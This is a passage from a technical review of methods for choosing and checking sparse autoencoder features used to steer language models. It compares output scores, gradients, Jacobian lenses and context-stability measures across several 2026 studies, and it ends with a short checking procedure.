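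and subtract the value before amplification from the value after it. They treat a fall in $C_k$ as a sharper distribution, but this can be the wrong way round. If two tokens go from 50% each to 99% and 1%, $C_2$ rises from 0.69 to 2.31. This doesn't affect their selection, because they rank features by the absolute change.

The researchers trained 30 SAEs for each of three models and scored them in the style of AxBench:

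| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score improved the average by 71% to 80%, which supports Arad's main finding in different SAEs and a model from another family. This result has the same limitation, because the average covers only the selected features.

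Wang and colleagues report that the change in token confidence did even better, improving on the output score by an average of 52.52%. The averages in their table imply about 30%, possibly because they averaged the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also steered with several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, so part of the improvement could come from choosing after seeing the results. They used the same number of features for both methods, but don't say whether they also picked the best group for the output score.

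If the advantage is real, the size of a feature's effect may matter more for selection than whether the effect matches the top of its logit profile. The profile would still help in finding candidates, because the change in token confidence doesn't show what a feature is about.

### Selection methods in 2026

**Labels from people.** Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and the tags that users had given them. They treated each feature as a classifier, which predicts a tag if the feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. They scored each match between a feature and a tag with a version of the F1 score:

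$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts correct predictions of the tag, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. The weight $w$ depends on the tag's frequency. With the researchers' settings, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag on 1% of posts, so the method favours features that are active on little besides their topic. The researchers kept tags with at least 50 posts, required an output score of at least 0.001, and took the 50 best matches.

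On Gemma-2-9B-it, steering with features from several forums scored about the same as the published LoRA result, but worse than prompting. The claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines is true only of some baselines. The features were also tested on different concepts from those used for the LoRA score, and these were probably easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They couldn't get good steering from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

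Output evidence was one of the filters, but removing it made only a modest difference. The pipeline's features steered better than random ones even without the output score, including when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia labels. This conflicts with Arad's conclusion that activations have little value for finding steering features, but the two studies measure different things. Arad's input score measures whether a feature is active on the same words it promotes, while Jørgensen and Hansen test whether it tracks a topic through a whole post. A topic usually continues from one sentence to the next, so a feature that detects it may also help the model stay on it, whereas a feature for the word "primary" need not promote that word again.

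Some of their examples also show the judge missing successful steering. A feature labelled "ornithology" turned a history of Walt Disney into the story of a "mousey-looking bird" that grew up among finches, but the judge scored it zero on including the concept. A "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and also got zero. For the "training" feature, a description based on the promoted words might have matched the text better than the label did.

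**Neighbouring features.** Liu, Wang and Zou (*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, 2026) steer with many features at once. They first rank features with existing methods, which compare activations. An SAE can split one concept into several similar features, and some of these may rank low even though they would help. They therefore keep some of the top features and fill the remaining places with features whose decoder directions are similar to those of the top features, giving less weight to the less similar ones.

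The work used no output evidence to select features, so it can't show what such evidence would add. Across 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, adding neighbours raised the success rate by a median of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.80% to 85.30%, was in making Llama's text less toxic, and the smallest was 0.02 points. On Gemma 3 12B, most results improved slightly and one got slightly worse.

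The neighbours aren't always obviously related to the original features. For the detoxification task, one original feature was described as "medical test results and their implications", and its nearest selected neighbour was about punctuation. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia and could be wrong. Comparing the tokens the two features promote would be a quick way to find out whether they are related.

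In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly a feature must be amplified. They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then used a check like Arad's to discard those with little effect on the output. For each remaining feature, they found the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

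Features with many similar decoder directions around them tended to need less amplification. The researchers suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, which may promote the same behaviour. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required coefficient was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but only −0.29 in the same layer of the 2B model and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Crowding can help rank features by how much amplification they need, but it can't predict the coefficient itself. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* also identifies crowding as the leading predictor of side effects in GPT-2 small, though not in every model. In Llama, all 300 candidates passed the output check, so the check didn't help with selection.

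**Gradients.** Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, directly compared activation-based scores with measured interventions. Their output evidence is the gradient of an answer's log probability, which shows how the answer would respond to a very small change in the activations. For a small amount $\alpha$ of feature $i$, the change is approximately

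$$\Delta \log p_w \approx \alpha\, d_i \cdot \nabla_x \log p_w .$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for a prompt, and multiplying it by the decoder directions estimates the change from steering with each feature. In the last layer, with the final norm's scale held fixed, this estimate equals the change that the logit profile predicts. In earlier layers, the gradient also includes how later layers respond. Unlike a logit profile, this method needs a target answer.

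The researchers tested the gradient on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and doing simple arithmetic. They compared it with a linear probe, which estimates a feature's effect from how the answer's probability varies with the feature's activation across prompts. For small steering steps, the gradients matched the measured effects almost exactly, while the probe's coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times larger than those effects. When removing a single feature caused a change, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

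In one example, the model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, but the broader tests gave similar results. They also steered with each candidate by an amount equal to its maximum observed activation. The gradient picked the feature with the largest effect in 16 of 28 combinations of a model and a task, the activation-based ranking in 3, and the probe in 1.

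This is the clearest evidence among the 2026 studies that output evidence improves selection. It supports an earlier argument in *Beyond Input Activations* (2025), which also used gradients to select features and found that steering with those features was more reliable. But these results provide little evidence about logit profiles in particular, because the gradient includes effects that are absent from the profile.

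Gradients also predict the effect of steering less reliably as steering gets stronger. At five times a feature's maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Arad's output score avoids this problem by using strong steering, but may therefore favour features that simply make the model repeat a word. For a known target, gradients can narrow a dictionary to a shortlist, which needs testing at the intended steering strength.

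## Checking whether the effect holds across contexts

A feature has only one logit profile, but its effect on the output can differ from text to text, because later layers respond to everything else in the text as well. If someone pushes the residual stream $h$ by a small amount $a$ along the decoder direction $d$, the logits change by approximately

$$\Delta\pi \approx a\,J(h)\,d .$$

The Jacobian $J(h)$ has one row per token and one column per dimension of the residual stream. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that dimension of $h$. These rates depend on the text, so the same change to $h$ can raise a logit in one text and lower it in another.

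Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the final vector's own sensitivity to $h$ is $I + R(h)$. The identity matrix $I$ passes the push along unchanged, and $R(h)$ contains the responses of all later layers. With vectors written as columns and the final norm's scale $s$ held fixed,

$$J(h)\,d = \frac{1}{s}\,W_U^{\top} G\,d \;+\; \frac{1}{s}\,W_U^{\top} G\,R(h)\,d .$$

The term without $R(h)$ is the logit profile divided by $s$. The other term is what the profile leaves out.

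### A toy feature in two texts

Suppose a model has two dimensions and a feature with the decoder direction (1, 0). The token " primary" has the unembedding vector (1, 0), and " school" has (0, 1). A later neuron activates only when the first coordinate of the residual stream exceeds 2, and it adds 2 to the second coordinate for each unit above that threshold. The first coordinate is 3 in a text where the feature is active and 0 in a neutral text.

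| Intervention | Change in " primary" | Change in " school" |
|---|---|---|
| Push of 1, according to the logit profile | +1 | 0 |
| Push of 1 in the active text | +1 | +2 |
| Push of 1 in the neutral text | +1 | 0 |
| Push of 4 in the neutral text | +4 | +4 |
| Removing the feature (−3) in the active text | −3 | −2 |

The profile is right about " primary" in every row but misses " school" in three of the four interventions. A small push makes $a\,J(h)\,d$ accurate, but the profile still leaves out the neuron's response in the active text. The profile and $J(h)\,d$ agree only when later layers respond little to the direction or happen to add more of the same effect. Agreement is most likely near the output, where few layers remain, and after the last layer $R(h)$ is zero.

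Even the correct Jacobian can give wrong predictions for large pushes. In the neutral text, it predicts no change in " school" at any strength because the neuron is off, but a push of 4 switches the neuron on. In the active text, it predicts that removing the feature will lower " school" by 6, three times the actual drop.

### Estimating what the profile leaves out

The most direct way to measure $J(h)\,d$ in one text is to run the model with and without a small push along $d$ and compare the outputs. The gradient method of Guo and colleagues gives the same information for one chosen token. TokenChange uses a much stronger push and averages the measured changes over many texts.

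*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related method that freezes the attention weights, gates and normalisation factors at their values for one input. The resulting "detached" Jacobian reproduces the model's output for that input almost exactly, in models up to Qwen 3 14B. But steering also changes the attention weights and gates, so the Jacobian shows how the output is composed but not how it would respond to steering.

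The most prominent recent method averages the Jacobian over many texts. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it as the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer $l$, they compute

$$\bar{K}_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z^{L}_{t'}}{\partial z^{l}_{t}}\right],$$

where the average covers a thousand prompts, every position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. This takes one matrix per layer, and anyone can then replace the ordinary logit profile with an averaged one:

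$$\bar{\ell} = W_U^{\top} G\,\bar{K}_l\,d .$$

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) takes a similar approach to fixed directions, applying the averaged Jacobian to each one and ranking tokens by their inner product with the result. Once the matrix is available, profiling a whole dictionary takes little more compute than it does with the ordinary profile. Neuronpedia hosts matrices for some open models, but a matrix may not suit every version of a model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refitted the Gemma matrix on 100 text sequences because the hosted version came from the base model and the study used the instruction-tuned model.

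The logit lens is the special case in which $\bar{K}_l$ is the identity, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, and the two lenses agree at the last layer. The Anthropic researchers report that in earlier layers the J-lens gives meaningful words where the logit lens gives unreadable ones. That comparison concerns whole activations, so it is only indirect evidence about decoder directions. In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens output is noisy and mostly uninterpretable too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed replication on a much smaller model.

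The J-lens also measures something slightly different from the logit profile, because it includes effects on later positions. The direct path affects only the position where the push is applied, so averaging over all later positions gives it much less weight. A version that covers only the current position is better suited to checking a logit profile. The Anthropic researchers tried one and found their qualitative results unchanged.

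### What an average can hide

In the toy example, the average response to a push of 1 is +1 for both tokens, which is wrong for " school" in both texts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in four open models, where the mean of the Jacobians across prompts can look unlike the Jacobian for any single prompt.

They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ for an output $\tau$ positions later, and let $G_c$ (not the matrix of gains) be its average over $\tau$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the averaged response is a product of three factors:

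$$\lVert \bar{K} v \rVert \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau} v\rVert}_{\text{magnitude}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau} v\rVert}}_{\text{lag coherence}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c\,G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}}_{\text{context coherence}} .$$

Lag coherence is high if the effect stays similar from one later position to the next, as it might for a document's topic. Context coherence is 1 if the push has an effect in the same direction in every text, and 0 if the effects cancel out. On held-out text, directions that the J-lens favours were more coherent than random directions in all four models.

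Ostrow and colleagues didn't test SAE features, but context coherence can be computed for any decoder direction. If a feature's averaged profile is weak, context coherence would help distinguish whether the feature does little or has strong effects that cancel out. A high value doesn't guarantee that the effect on a particular token holds across contexts. If only the current position counts, the toy feature has responses of (1, 2) and (1, 0) and a context coherence of 0.87, even though it affects " school" in only one of the two texts.

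### Removing the same feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation for thousands of SAE features. They used three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, works as follows:

1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
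2. Replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and record the logits.
3. Do the same with the feature removed from the reconstruction.
4. Subtract the logits in step 2 from those in step 3.
5. Scale each list of changes to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and compare the directions.

Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's own errors out of the comparison. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the scaled changes, their average agreement is

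$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k .$$

A feature counts as a "directed ray" if $C$ is at least 0.8, meaning that removing it always shifts the logits in nearly the same direction. Features that score lower are tested for whether their effects lie on one line but point both ways, form a few clusters, or stay within a few dimensions. The label "unresolved" covers effects that spread over many dimensions, and "undefined" means that no category fitted, even loosely.

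The researchers expected the pattern to depend on what a feature does. A "value-like" feature carries fixed information, such as a link to France. A "pointer-like" feature supports an operation, such as copying whatever word followed an earlier phrase, so the tokens it promotes should change with the text.

To find value-like features, they used prompts about the countries of cities. They searched for features that could change the model's answer from France to Japan, for example, without changing other facts about the city. For pointer-like features, they used four tasks:

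- copying a word from a repeated random sequence
- giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words
- applying rules about invented categories
- translating words, which also draws on the model's stored vocabulary

Researchers kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and met a similar requirement across different prompt families. In one SAE, removing nine such features together lowered accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% after removing nine other features that were similarly active.

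The results below cover value-like features with at least eight usable contexts, and all the selected pointer-like features:

| Pattern of effects | Value-like, ReLU SAE (7,715) | Value-like, TopK SAE (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka SAE (1,750) | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| One line with both signs, or several clusters | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
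| Few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Unresolved | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |

(A pointer-like feature selected for several tasks counts once for each. A Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.)

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features and 3 of the 239 pointer-like ones had a single shared direction. This is expected for the pointer-like group, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to affect different logits each time. No list of tokens can describe such a feature, but a sentence about the copying operation might.

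The value-like result is more surprising, although the label is loose. The search selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, a fifth of its dictionary, and many of these probably have little to do with countries specifically. The "undefined" features fell between the categories, whose cutoffs Hoang and colleagues describe as reporting thresholds and not universal constants, so these features are not necessarily inconsistent.

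A cutoff of 0.8 is strict when each direction covers about 256,000 tokens. In the toy example, the responses (1, 2) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.45, so the feature would fail even though it promotes " primary" equally in both texts. A real feature could reliably promote its top ten tokens and still fail because thousands of smaller changes vary. The measure also counts any shift that all the logits share, even though such a shift doesn't affect the probabilities.

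Hoang and colleagues provide strong evidence that one fixed vector rarely captures a mid-layer feature's whole effect. They didn't compare the measured changes with the logit profile, so their work doesn't show how often the top of the profile is right. All the features came from one layer in the middle of the model, and a later layer would probably have more directed rays.

### Predicting stability and side effects

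Evan Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tests whether statistics that take little compute can identify features with inconsistent effects before steering. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, adding the feature's decoder direction once, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of a text. Some texts strongly activated the feature, some were chosen at random, and in others the feature was weak or inactive.

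Stability is the average cosine similarity between the logit changes in each text and the feature's mean change, ignoring the sign. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later SAE whose activations move by more than 0.05. In the main test on new texts, Duan compared features predicted to steer cleanly with features predicted to steer badly. The average stability of these two groups gives an idea of the typical level in each model:

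| Model | Layers after the push | Average stability of the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54 and 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 and 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21 and 0.22 |

Stability is highest where the fewest layers remain, as the Jacobian argument predicts, although the models also differ in size, training and SAEs. These scores are higher than they would be on Hoang's measure, because similarity to a mean is higher than similarity between individual effects. For many effects of equal size and mostly the same sign, the average pairwise similarity is about the square of the stability score. This estimate is roughly 0.65 to 0.77 in Pythia, close to the cutoff for a directed ray, but only about 0.05 in Llama.

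The Gemma figures may understate the stability of ordinary steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of about 772 in the instruction-tuned version of this model. If the activations here were similarly long, a push of 1 changed them by about a tenth of a percent, so rounding errors could account for part of the measured effect.

One statistic that takes little compute is the length of the logit profile, $\lVert \ell_i\rVert$, which measures how strongly the feature affects the logits overall through the direct path. Its rank correlation with collateral spread was 0.464 in Llama and 0.391 in Pythia, so in both models, features with a larger direct effect on the output tended to disturb more of the later features.

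In Llama, much of this may reflect the size of the push. Its SAE's decoder directions vary in length, so the same coefficient pushes harder with some features than with others. Decoder length alone correlated with collateral spread at 0.414. Decoder length can't explain the Pythia result, because all of Pythia's decoder directions have the same length. Both correlations also use the raw count of disturbed features. Someone who adjusts each feature's strength to get the same overall effect would care more about the count per unit of effect.

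Duan also trained a simple regression on direct-logit statistics alone, including the profile's length, its largest score and its entropy, and used it to choose features for steering on new texts:

| Model and dictionary | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.864 | 0.807 | 0.000009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 features | 0.219 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
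| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 features | 0.258 | 0.210 | 0.012 |

The gain in Pythia is clear, but it may be partly because the selected features also had larger effects. The smaller Llama dictionary showed no significant gain. The gain in the larger one was significant, but it was one of six main comparisons for that dictionary and wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Selecting by direct-logit statistics didn't significantly reduce collateral spread per unit of effect in any of the three cases.

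The logit profile therefore partly predicts how consistently a feature will steer, but it cannot replace a test, because effects varied greatly from text to text even in the better Llama group.

### Why early features pass one test and fail another

Two findings about early layers seem to conflict. Liu and Deng found that removing a feature with a coherent profile changes its top token's logit even in early layers. But Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero throughout the first half of the Gemma 2 models, so amplifying an early feature rarely makes its promoted tokens likely.

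*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) supports the ablation result and also reports the direction of the change, which Liu and Deng's absolute values don't show. In all eight combinations of model and SAE, removing features tied to a single token lowered that token's logit more than removing matched controls did, even for the quarter of features with the weakest activations.

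The two kinds of test differ in at least four ways:

| | Ablation | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that activates the feature most | "In my experience," |
| Position | A token on which the feature is naturally active | The comma at the end of the prompt |
| Sign and size | Removes the feature's natural activation | Adds ten times the activation of the position's most active feature |
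| Measure | Change in one token's logit | Probability of one promoted token |

The choice of measure explains a good deal. To raise a token's probability from one in a million to 1%, its logit must rise by about 9.2 relative to the others. That is far more than the median change of 1.36 that Liu and Deng measured in layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. If the response were linear, about seven times the natural activation would raise the logit by 9.2, and Arad's method pushes harder than that. The later layers may therefore respond differently to the same direction in the neutral prompt. They may also counteract it, since Gerstner and Schütze found that later neurons tend to remove the directions they detect. A very large push can also overwhelm the information those layers need to make sensible predictions.

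Another difference is that Liu and Deng tested only features with coherent profiles, while Arad and colleagues chose theirs at random. A fair comparison would require adding and removing the same early features, both in texts that activate them and in neutral texts, and recording logits and probabilities each time.

Liu and Deng's other measure suggests that the ablations affect more than one token. Removing a feature that passed changed the next-token distribution by a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, depending on the layer, versus at most 0.005 for the comparison features. The upper end is comparable to the steering levels of 0.25 and 0.5 in Gur-Arieh's output test, but the lower end is so slight that a reader of the generated text might not notice it.

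### A short checking procedure

For a feature that matters to a project, a few hundred short runs can show whether its logit profile holds across contexts:

1. **Choose three groups of contexts.** Use about 32 texts in which the feature is strongly active, 32 in which it is weakly active, and 32 neutral texts like those in which it will be used. Hoang and colleagues treat most results from fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory. Vary the topic and the word that comes next, or a copying feature may look as if it promotes one token.
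2. **Remove the feature where it is active.** Compare the result with removing another feature that contributes a vector of similar length at the same position.
3. **Add the feature in all three groups.** Try half its typical activation, its typical activation, twice that amount, and the strength planned for steering. Include a negative push and a random direction of the same length.
4. **Record the logits at the position of the push and at the next few positions.** Subtract the median change from every token's change, so that a shift shared by the whole vocabulary doesn't count.
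5. **Compare the changes with the profile.** For each of the top ten tokens, note the share of contexts in which it moves in the expected direction, and its probability before and after. Also compute the cosine similarity between the changes and the profile, and between the changes in different contexts.
6. **Count the side effects.** Record the KL divergence and, if a later SAE is available, the number of its features that move.

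The most useful of these figures for checking a written description is the share of contexts in which the top tokens move as expected. If that share is high, the description can be accurate even when the cosine similarities are low, because the feature's effect may vary only on tokens the description doesn't cover.

If the changes agree only within one group of texts, the description should name the condition, as in "promotes units of time after the name of an event". If the promoted token depends on the content of each prompt, it is better to describe the operation, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. If the effect appears at typical activations but disappears or reverses at the planned steering strength, the description may be correct while the feature is still a poor choice for steering.
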